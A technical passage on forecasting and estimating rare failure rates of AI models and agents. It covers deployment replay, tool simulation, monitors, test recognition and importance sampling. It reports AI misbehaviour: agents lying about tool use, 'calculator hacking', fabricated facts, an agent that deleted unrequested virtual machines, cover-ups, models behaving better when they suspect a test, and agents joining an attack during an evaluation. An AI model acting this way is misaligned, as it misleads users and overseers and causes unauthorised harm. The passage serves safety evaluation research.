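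OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a log-scale correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates over 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. The correlation overstates the method's accuracy because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so forecasts based only on each category's usual frequency would also score well. The median error is more informative. It was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have a forecast near 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times larger.

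A forecaster with no simulation could simply assume that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation improves on this for GPT-5.4. If the graders flag K of N production replies, a forecast p gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big],$$

which is lower the less surprising the forecast makes the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely decide the average, because the score depends on the absolute number of flagged replies.

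| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it was badly wrong on fabricated facts. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search, was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

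The simulation gave better forecasts than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers can't use this split to decide when to trust a forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The simulation also did better than rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

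The study also used an automated audit to look for behaviours missing from the list of 20. The audit would have found calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. It found nothing new in about 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4. If the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and at most ten new kinds exist, then, with 95% confidence, no new kind occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. A failure as rare as the office agent's would occur about seven times in a sample of this size, so the audit could miss it even if these assumptions hold.

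### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations changed after the old model's traffic was recorded. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}$$

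The factor r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4) compares the same model on the same traffic in the replay and in the product, so it measures the error due to the environment. The remaining factor keeps the model and environment fixed and changes only the source of the prefixes, so it measures the effect of the shift in traffic. A forecast can be accurate by luck if the two effects cancel, for example if the environment halves a rate and the shift in traffic doubles it.

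The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated replies in the study and the software behind ChatGPT.

Shifts in traffic also matter. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the variation. The researchers conclude that prefixes from the most recent weeks would probably have been better than the long windows they used.

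Outsiders usually have no access to recent traffic. When Williams and colleagues replaced it with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the replay still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, so an external auditor could use public logs for a rough ranking.

A developer can measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, a safety report published with the model, and again found a median error of 1.5. It then compared simulations of the two models, so that any distortion common to both would cancel, and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 30% fewer replies that misrepresent completed work. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because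 it had changed the simulation pipeline too much since making them.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat conversation contains most of what a model needs to write the next reply. An agent also needs its files, servers and accounts, which may have changed since the original run. Reconstructing all of them is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

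Williams and colleagues used a second language model to produce the tool results instead. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. GPT-5.4 had been the original agent, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four sources of context:

- The original session. A tool call identical to a recorded one got the recorded result, and a similar call got a plausible variation. This also reproduced temporary service failures, which matter because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. It helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
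- The code repository as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator could run commands there and return the real output if they needed no network or other outside resource.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which showed what the output of a given tool normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so the simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned.

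To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no extra context and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four sources. Each source appeared to help by itself, and the gains added up.

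A score near 50% could also mean that the judge is weak. The researchers tried to guard against this by improving the judge and the simulator in turn over eight rounds. In the later tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the judge, the judge picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time, so it could still detect some differences.

The average score also barely reflects rare events. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 contains an unusual tool result, such as a web page with a hidden instruction, that makes the agent fail. If the simulator never produced such results, the judge's average score would change by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, but the simulation would miss all of these failures.

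Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, the rates were barely within the error bars of the real ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a replay of internal coding sessions in which a monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The later GPT-5.6 card, which uses a similar scale, defines level 3 as an action that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. The level 3 rate was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and no session reached level 4. In a sample of 120,000 sessions, 0.01% is 12 cases, which gives a relative error of about 29%, so a difference of a third between two models could easily go unnoticed.

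The simulation predicted more level 3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use later showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and deleted working files.

### Failures that build up over several replies

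Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. An agent may make many tool calls in that reply, so a whole failure can occur within it. But the older model produced the prefix, and the new model might never have reached that situation, or might have reached a more dangerous one.

For the office agent, the resulting error could be about tenfold. Suppose a developer replays it one step at a time, using prefixes from a predecessor that behaved identically except that it opened private data a tenth as often (0.001 per step instead of 0.01). The predecessor's traffic has only about a tenth as many situations in which a draft to an outsider is open. The new agent sends the draft from each of these with a probability of 0.001, as it would in real use, so the replay would forecast about one failure in a million runs when the true figure is ten in a million. The forecast would be right if the predecessor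 had behaved exactly like the new agent, because the prefixes would then contain every situation in the correct proportion.

The replay in this example would show that the new agent opens private data ten times as often. This would be a useful warning, but only if the developer had thought to track access to private data.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Most of their categories cover behavior that can occur in a single reply, such as inventing a fact, so the finding may not apply to failures that require several turns.

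The alternative is to simulate whole conversations, which requires simulated users as well as simulated tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that answer customers' questions about payment cards at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. A language model plays each customer and reacts to what the agent says, while the system intercepts tool calls and returns invented results, so the conversation history depends on what the agent under test does.

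The team compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four deployed versions of the agent, using five pass-or-fail criteria. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote much more. Only 22% wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Experts who read transcripts without knowing their origin correctly identified 70% of the simulated ones and 84% of the real ones.

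Nubank used the simulator to choose between versions, which requires less accuracy than estimating a rate. In a live trial, the agent developed with the simulator resolved a larger share of cases without human support than its predecessor, by 4.9 percentage points. The failures the team measured were common, with an average failure rate of 44% in production for one version, so the study is not evidence about rare ones. The simulation also did not test the bank's backend systems, so failures that depend on a delay or a real side effect could not have appeared.

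Like any direct count, replay is also limited by its sample size. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate to account for this. They add that this would not help with failures that arise only when a new model has abilities its predecessor lacked, because the old prefixes may never elicit them.

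### Models that recognise a test

A test can also give the wrong rate because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had a separate instance of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judge whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9 to 100% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests. Replay therefore seems to remove most of the signs of a test. The judgments depended largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. Many of the misclassified production conversations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

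A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on it, so the researchers also examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about oversight in general, which they call metagaming, appeared in 62 to 76% of the test samples and 0.12% of production conversations. A monitor judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments.

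If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing will underestimate its failure rate, and running more tests will not correct this. Suppose the office agent fails once in 100,000 runs when it believes its situation is real, and a tenth as often when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of test runs, it will fail in about 1 in 920,000 of them. The bias could also go the other way, if an agent takes more risks when it believes its actions have no real consequences.

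### Monitoring agents in use

Once an agent is in use, its operator can observe it without simulation but still has to find the failures. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 real internal transcripts that people had rated at level 3, and that the monitor caught them 97.6% of the time. To see how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure, the researchers removed or stripped down the category descriptions in its instructions. It still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so a count of confirmed failures could miss more than half the level 3 cases of a new kind of failure.

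Anthropic has also released figures from monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an unofficial set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the company found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. *Claude Code*, another page of the notes, reports clear cover-ups by Anthropic's coding agent in fewer than one in a million transcripts.

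These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because the companies define misbehaviour differently and count different units. A completion is one model output, so if each run has 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 1% of runs contain the behaviour. Converting to a failure probability per run requires knowing how long the runs are and whether the flagged completions are concentrated in a few runs.

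### What users' corrections reveal

Researchers outside the companies can study sessions that users have made public. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software repositories. Some developers had saved their chat histories to public repositories, and others had opted into a service that logs sessions publicly. The researchers counted an episode of misalignment only when the developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent had done.

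GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted candidate episodes with supporting quotations. A second pass removed candidates that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The agent most often violated an explicit instruction (38% of episodes). In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse.

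Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work. If each happened in a different session, the rate is about 1 in 1,900 sessions, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 1,000. This interval accounts for chance variation in the count, but not errors in rating severity. The model that rated severity agreed with the experts on 64 of 100 sampled episodes, and a few misclassifications could change the count of 11 substantially.

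The study cannot include failures that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. Small coding errors are more likely to be missing than broken rules, because developers often complain when an agent breaks a rule but may fix a small error by hand and say nothing. The office agent's failure would rarely appear in such data, because the email goes to an outsider and the user may never learn of it.

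The data alone do not show what share of failures users notice and report, just as a grader's results are hard to interpret when its catch rate is unknown. A drop in reported failures could mean that the agent has improved, or that users check its work less carefully. The developers in the study are also unusual because they chose to publish their sessions, and the sample underrepresents private projects and work inside companies.

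### Changing traffic and clustered failures

Observational data accumulate over months in which models, users and tasks all change. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of explicit instructions made up a growing share of episodes. An average over the period may not describe the agents in use at its end. OpenAI similarly warns that its replay estimates are affected by drift in both production traffic and the company's processing of it. If only the mix of tasks has changed, an operator can recompute the failure probability using each kind of task's new share, provided that the old data include every kind.

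Runs in real use are also not independent. In the coding data, a session had a 51.9% chance of containing misalignment if the previous session in the same repository did, and a 33.6% chance if it did not. This difference implies a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions. Sessions in one repository share code, instructions and a developer, which could explain the correlation without one failure causing the next.

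Correlation reduces the amount of information in a sample. In a simple model where each repository contributes m sessions and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the total count is larger than for independent sessions by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With about 12.6 sessions per repository and ρ = 0.18, the factor is about 3.1, so the 20,574 sessions would be equivalent to about 6,600 independent ones. This figure is uncertain because distant sessions are probably less alike and some repositories contribute far more sessions than others.

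Rare failures can cluster much more strongly. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Suppose the office agent's failures come in batches of 100, whenever many runs read the same malicious web page, and that a batch occurs once every ten days on average. At a million runs a day, the expected number of failures is still ten a day, but about 90% of days have none. After one day with no failures, an operator who applied the rule of three would conclude that the rate is below 0.3 per 100,000, when it is actually 1 per 100,000. A month would contain about 300 failures, which would give a relative error of 6% if the runs were independent, but because the failures come from only about three batches, the error is closer to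 58%.

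## Sampling from a version of the agent that fails more often

Direct sampling takes about ten million runs to estimate the office agent's failure probability with a relative error of 10%. A tester who can alter the agent may need far fewer. The tester runs a version that fails often, then scales each observed failure down by as much as the alteration raised its probability. Statisticians call this importance sampling and call the altered distribution the proposal.

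### The weight that corrects for the alteration

Let P(τ) be the probability that the original agent produces a particular trace τ, and Q(τ) the probability that the altered agent does. As before, Φ(τ) is 1 if the trace contains the failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the total probability of all failing traces. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(τ) turns this total into an average over runs of the altered agent:

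$$p=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\Phi(\tau)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\,\Phi(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q}\big[W(\tau)\,\Phi(\tau)\big],\qquad W(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$$

The tester draws n runs from the proposal, adds up the importance weights W(τ) of the runs that fail, and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions of the test) as long as the proposal can produce every failing run that the original agent can.

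For the office agent, suppose the tester raises each exit towards failure to 0.05, lowers the matching exit to Done to 0.05 and leaves the chance of staying put at 0.90. The agent now passes each stage half the time, so one run in eight fails. A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its transitions. Staying put contributes 0.90/0.90 = 1, and a failing run takes each of the three dangerous exits once, so every failing run has the same weight:

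$$W=\frac{0.01}{0.05}\times\frac{0.001}{0.05}\times\frac{0.001}{0.05}=0.00008$$

The estimate is the share of runs that fail multiplied by 0.00008. On average, this is 0.125 × 0.00008 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 700 runs, of which about 88 fail. Runs of the altered agent last 17.5 steps on average, so the test takes about 12,000 steps instead of 110 million.

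Yang and colleagues split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. If r is the chance that a run from the proposal fails, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right]$$

where D, a chi-squared divergence, measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different failing traces. In the example, the proposal makes every failing trace 12,500 times more likely, so D is 0. With r = 1/8, the squared relative error is 7/n.

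A perfect proposal would have r = 1 and D = 0, and a single run would give the exact answer. For the office agent, that proposal sets every dangerous exit to 0.10 and every exit to Done to 0. Each run then fails with a weight of exactly 0.00001. For a real agent, building the perfect proposal requires knowing the chance of eventual failure from every point in a run. Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of the run this chance is the quantity the tester wants to estimate.

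### A route that the proposal misses

Suppose the office agent opens private files half as often as before, so that emails cause only 0.5 failures per 100,000 runs. It can also fail in a single step from Working by sharing a private file through a public link, with a probability of one in two million at each step. This adds 0.5 failures per 100,000 runs, so the total is still 1 per 100,000. A tester who has thought only of email raises the probabilities of the same three exits to 0.05 and doesn't change the probability of sharing a public link.

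In 700 runs, the tester again sees about 88 failures, all by email, and reports a rate of 0.5 per 100,000 with a relative error of about 10%. The true rate is twice the reported one. The chance that any of the 700 runs uses the public link is only 0.35%. If one does, its weight is 1, and it pushes the estimate above 140 per 100,000. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly report about half the true rate.

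The usual diagnostic does not reveal the problem. It is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the unequal ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

All the email failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size among the observed failures is as high as it can be. But the weights in a batch can look steady while a route that never appeared in it makes the true variance arbitrarily large. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language models.

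Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured this effect on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum falls too far to the left or right about twice in 100,000 runs. One method learned to push in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so repeating the test would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer. They knew it was wrong only because they had also run the unaltered system ten million times.

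A common precaution is to draw some runs from the original agent. If half the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 2. This prevents very large overestimates but doesn't make the public link easier to find.

### Why long runs are hard

The importance weight in the example does not depend on the length of the run, because the proposal leaves the chance of staying in the same state unchanged. A language model with altered parameters, however, assigns slightly different probabilities to almost everything it writes, including text unrelated to the failure, so each step multiplies the run's importance weight by another ratio.

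Suppose the logarithm of this ratio has variance v at each step, independently of the other steps. After T steps, the log-weight has variance s² = vT and is roughly normal. Importance weights always average 1 under the proposal, which forces the mean of the log-weight to be −s²/2. The average of W² is then e<sup>s²</sup>, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[W])^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}=n\,e^{-vT}$$

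With v = 0.1, a typical step changes a probability by a factor of only about 1.4, but the effect grows exponentially with the number of steps. The last column of the table shows the result if this noise affects the failing runs of the office agent's proposal and one run in eight still fails.

| Steps in a failing run | Effective sample size falls by a factor of | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
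| No noise | 1 | 700 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 150 | 119,000 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 18 million |
| 200 | 490 million | 390 billion |

Beyond about 94 steps, sampling from the altered agent takes more runs than the ten million needed for direct sampling. At 200 steps, half of all weights are less than 1/22,000 of the average, so a test of ordinary size will usually miss the large weights and return an estimate that is far too low. The tester may not notice, because the results show no sign of the missing weights.

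The weights vary less when the proposal is closer to the original model. The tester can use the altered model for only part of a run and the original for the rest, where the ratio is exactly 1.

### Changing the tasks

A tester can change which tasks the agent receives or what it does on them. The agent in an earlier example fails only on 1 task in 1,000, where it fails in 1% of runs. If the tester draws those tasks half the time, one run in 200 fails, and each failing run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% then takes about 20,000 runs. The model is unchanged, so the tester needs only its outputs and a way to recognise the dangerous tasks. This approach doesn't help with the office agent, which fails equally often on every task.

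Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared ways of altering a small language model's input to estimate how often it would produce a given next token on random input. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the input was random. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, each of which drew every token independently. For each distribution they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and they had measured these probabilities by direct sampling on a far larger scale. Each method could use the equivalent of about 65,000 passes through the model, too few for direct sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

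Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One used the model's gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score, then made each of those tokens more likely, independently of the others. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score, so it could find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the target token. It does not search for inputs that produce that token. The better version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 10,000 samples give 100 million artificial ones.

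Both forms of importance sampling were more accurate than extrapolation, and all the methods beat direct sampling. Of the two forms of importance sampling, the random walk did better on the larger models and the gradient method on the smaller ones. The simplest extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution to the target token's score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The accuracy measure ranks the methods but can't be converted into a number of runs saved. ARC also adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, which requires true probabilities to fit to.

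Activation extrapolation could still help when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would be similarly hard to catch by sampling.

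*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, targets the office agent's failure rate of one in 100,000, or 99.999% reliability. The researchers used templates for school math problems whose numbers can vary, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. On one template, about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors came from certain values, such as those that require multiplying 35 by 43.

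The cross-entropy method located the errors. It draws a batch of samples, keeps those that failed or came closest to failing, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. Across three models, this needed up to 156 times fewer answers than drawing problems uniformly. That best case depends on failures being concentrated on inputs that a few parameters can describe, and an agent's tasks rarely come in that form. The method also learns only from failures it has already seen, and a version of it caused the pendulum estimate to miss half of the failures.

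### Changing what the model writes

Importance sampling over outputs keeps the input fixed and alters the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes one way to do this without training. The researchers average a model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model writes. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful replies common.

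They make the steered model more like the original in two ways. First, they mix the two models' probabilities at every token. This keeps every reply possible but limits the weight only loosely, since each token could double it even in an equal mixture. Second, they use the steered model for the first part of a reply and the original for the rest. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method on 10% of the requests, then use the same settings for all of them.

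The researchers tested this on five models with 313 harmful requests. They drew 1,000 replies per request from the altered model, and the resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 replies from the original. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that about 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often the models told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy) and how often they made up facts, using 20 harmless but leading prompts for each, and the advantage over direct sampling was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

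The check covers only part of the range in which the method would be most useful. It excludes requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, since there was nothing to compare with. For Olmo-3-7B, this removes about 82% of the requests. The smallest rate that 10,000 samples could show was 1 in 10,000, so the check can't confirm some of the study's estimates, which are as low as 5 in a trillion.

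Rewording a request often changed its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was about 1 in a million, but 19% for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. Estimating a deployment's failure probability therefore also requires sampling over inputs.

### Training the proposal

Steering needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, which are scarce if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. They keep the exact definition of the event for the final estimate, but train on a substitute signal that gives useful feedback before the event has occurred. For example, if the event is that a reply contains a certain word, the substitute is the average log-probability that the model assigns to that word at each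 position.

Training on this signal alone would push the copy towards a few easy ways of producing the event, so the training objective also penalises the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The researchers strengthen this penalty when the sample weights become too uneven and relax it when the weights are steady. After training, they draw new samples and weight them in the usual way.

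The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long, and the main events were the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Unusually for rare events, their true probabilities are fairly easy to measure, because the model assigns the target token a probability at each position in an ordinary reply, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, and averaging over about a million replies, gave reference values with errors of around 1% for the rarest events.

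Estimates were considered accurate enough if 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true probability. For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Including training, the method was a median of 5,670 times more efficient across the 80 settings with probabilities between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-7</sup>.

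The method saves much less computation for less extreme events. In a test with three required words in a fixed order, it needed 12 times fewer samples than direct sampling for an event with a probability of 1 in 390, but used about 59 times more computation once training was included. For an event with a probability of 1 in 800,000, it used about 35 times less. These figures imply that training took as much computation as roughly 68,000 ordinary samples. Direct sampling meets the factor-of-ten standard once it has a 95% chance of producing the event at least once, which takes about 3/p samples for an event with probability p, as in the rule of three. At the office agent's probability of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 samples, so training a proposal would reduce computation only about fourfold. The saving grows if the tester wants a more precise estimate, provided the weights stay steady enough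 to give one.

The method also depends on a substitute signal that covers every route to the event. Yang and colleagues argue that it is much safer for the signal to be too broad, which wastes samples, than too narrow, which misses failures. They suggest training on a necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command when the real failure is deleting data with stolen permissions. For the office agent, this might be sending anything outside the organisation, including public links. In a small test, a proposal trained to produce one word was most accurate when the event was that word appearing, and its error grew when the event also allowed other words or required more of them.

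### Sampling without an altered model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics that leaves the model unchanged. They give each completion a numerical score φ, such as how hard it is to read. They then sample from a tilted distribution, in which the model's probability for each completion is multiplied by e<sup>−λφ</sup>. The sign of λ determines whether high or low scores are favoured.

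Samples are drawn with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed to visit each completion in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution. At each step, the program cuts the current completion at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. Dorman and colleagues run such walks for several values of λ and combine them. The model's own probability cancels out of the combined weight, leaving only the scores.

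They applied this to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and studied completions that were unusually hard to read or had unusually high or low probabilities. These quantities vary by degrees, so they can guide the walk toward rare completions. When the outcome is only failure or no failure, the tester has to find a related score to guide the walk until a failure occurs.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their events with known probabilities, using the target token's average log-probability as the score. The random walks estimated 60 per 100,000 for an event with a true rate of 62, and 0.74 for one with a true rate of 1.15. Iterative unalignment gave a similar estimate of 0.75 for the second event. For the three rarer events, with probabilities of about 1 in 560,000 and below, the walks never produced the event, so the estimate was zero, yet a standard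 convergence check did not detect a problem. The random walks had 1.38 times as much computing time as iterative unalignment. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and did not tune the walks for each event, so better settings might have let them find rarer events.

### From single replies to whole runs

All the language-model results above concern single tokens, answers or completions. None of these studies sampled whole runs of a model that uses tools. In the closest work, Delecki and colleagues sampled complete runs of 20 to 200 steps, but these were runs of simulated control systems with no language model.

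Besides the pendulum, their systems were a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 fighter that must pull up before it hits the ground. Failure probabilities ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000. In each case, random disturbances such as sensor errors cause the failures. At each step, the method draws the disturbance from a learned proposal distribution that depends on the system's current state, so it can push a pendulum further in the direction it is already falling.

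Training uses a softened definition of failure, in which runs that come close to failing count a little. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the average error was between 6 and 18%, compared with 28 to 81% for direct sampling. On the F-16, which had the longest runs, the error was 9%, and direct sampling would need about 1.2 million runs to match that. The reference values had errors of up to about 7%, since ten million runs of the pendulum produce only about 200 failures. The F-16 result shows that weights need not collapse over 200 steps if the proposal is well fitted. However, each step involved only six random numbers, while one step of a language model agent can involve hundreds of tokens.

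Delecki and colleagues do not need to know how the aircraft or the controller works. Both P and Q contain the same probabilities for these responses, which cancel in the ratio. The same happens for an agent. If the tools respond in the same way whichever model is calling them, the weight contains only the model's own probabilities for its response G<sub>k</sub> to the context C<sub>k</sub> at each step:

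$$W(\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P(G_k\mid C_k)}{Q(G_k\mid C_k)}$$

To calculate this weight, the tester needs the probability of every token under both models, including tokens in hidden reasoning and in any summary the model writes of its history. A developer has these probabilities for its own model, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but a customer using a closed model through a commercial API usually cannot get them. The calculation must also use the deployed sampling settings. If the product discards unlikely tokens before sampling, a run containing one has a weight of zero because it could never occur in real use.

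The proposal could come from training, steering or a prompt that encourages the failure. A prompt is the simplest because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The tester generates responses with the extra instruction and then computes how likely the same responses would be without it. If the instruction changes the agent's overall writing style, most of the importance weights will quickly shrink toward zero.

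The tools also have to respond as they would in reality. An agent that fails in one run in eight can't be given real email accounts, so the tester has to use an isolated copy or a simulation, which introduces the errors that replay studies found. Importance sampling corrects only for the change to the model. If the test environment halves the agent's failure rate, or the original model would behave better because it recognises the test, the weighted estimate will have the same bias as a direct count in that environment. Testing conversations also requires a simulated user. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for conversations of several turns that relies on a model of the user, but its experiments use single turns.

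The length of a run is the greater obstacle. If a step contains 200 tokens, keeping the log-weight variance to 0.1 per step allows only 0.0005 per token, so a typical token's probability can change by only about 2%. Changes that small might hardly raise the failure rate, unless the proposal makes larger changes at a few decisions and almost none elsewhere. For the office agent, the tester could alter the model only when private data is open and the agent is about to choose a tool. This would keep the weights steady over long runs, but the tester would have to know in advance which decisions matter, and failures that begin elsewhere would remain as rare as before.

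## Splitting a run into stages and testing each stage

Importance weights become useless over long runs because an altered agent adds noise to them at every step. Splitting produces more failures without altering the agent. The tester saves runs that are partway to a failure, starts many copies from those points, and estimates the chance of passing each stage separately. Kahn and Harris described the idea in a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Variants are called multilevel splitting, importance splitting and subset simulation.

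### Multiplying the chances of the stages

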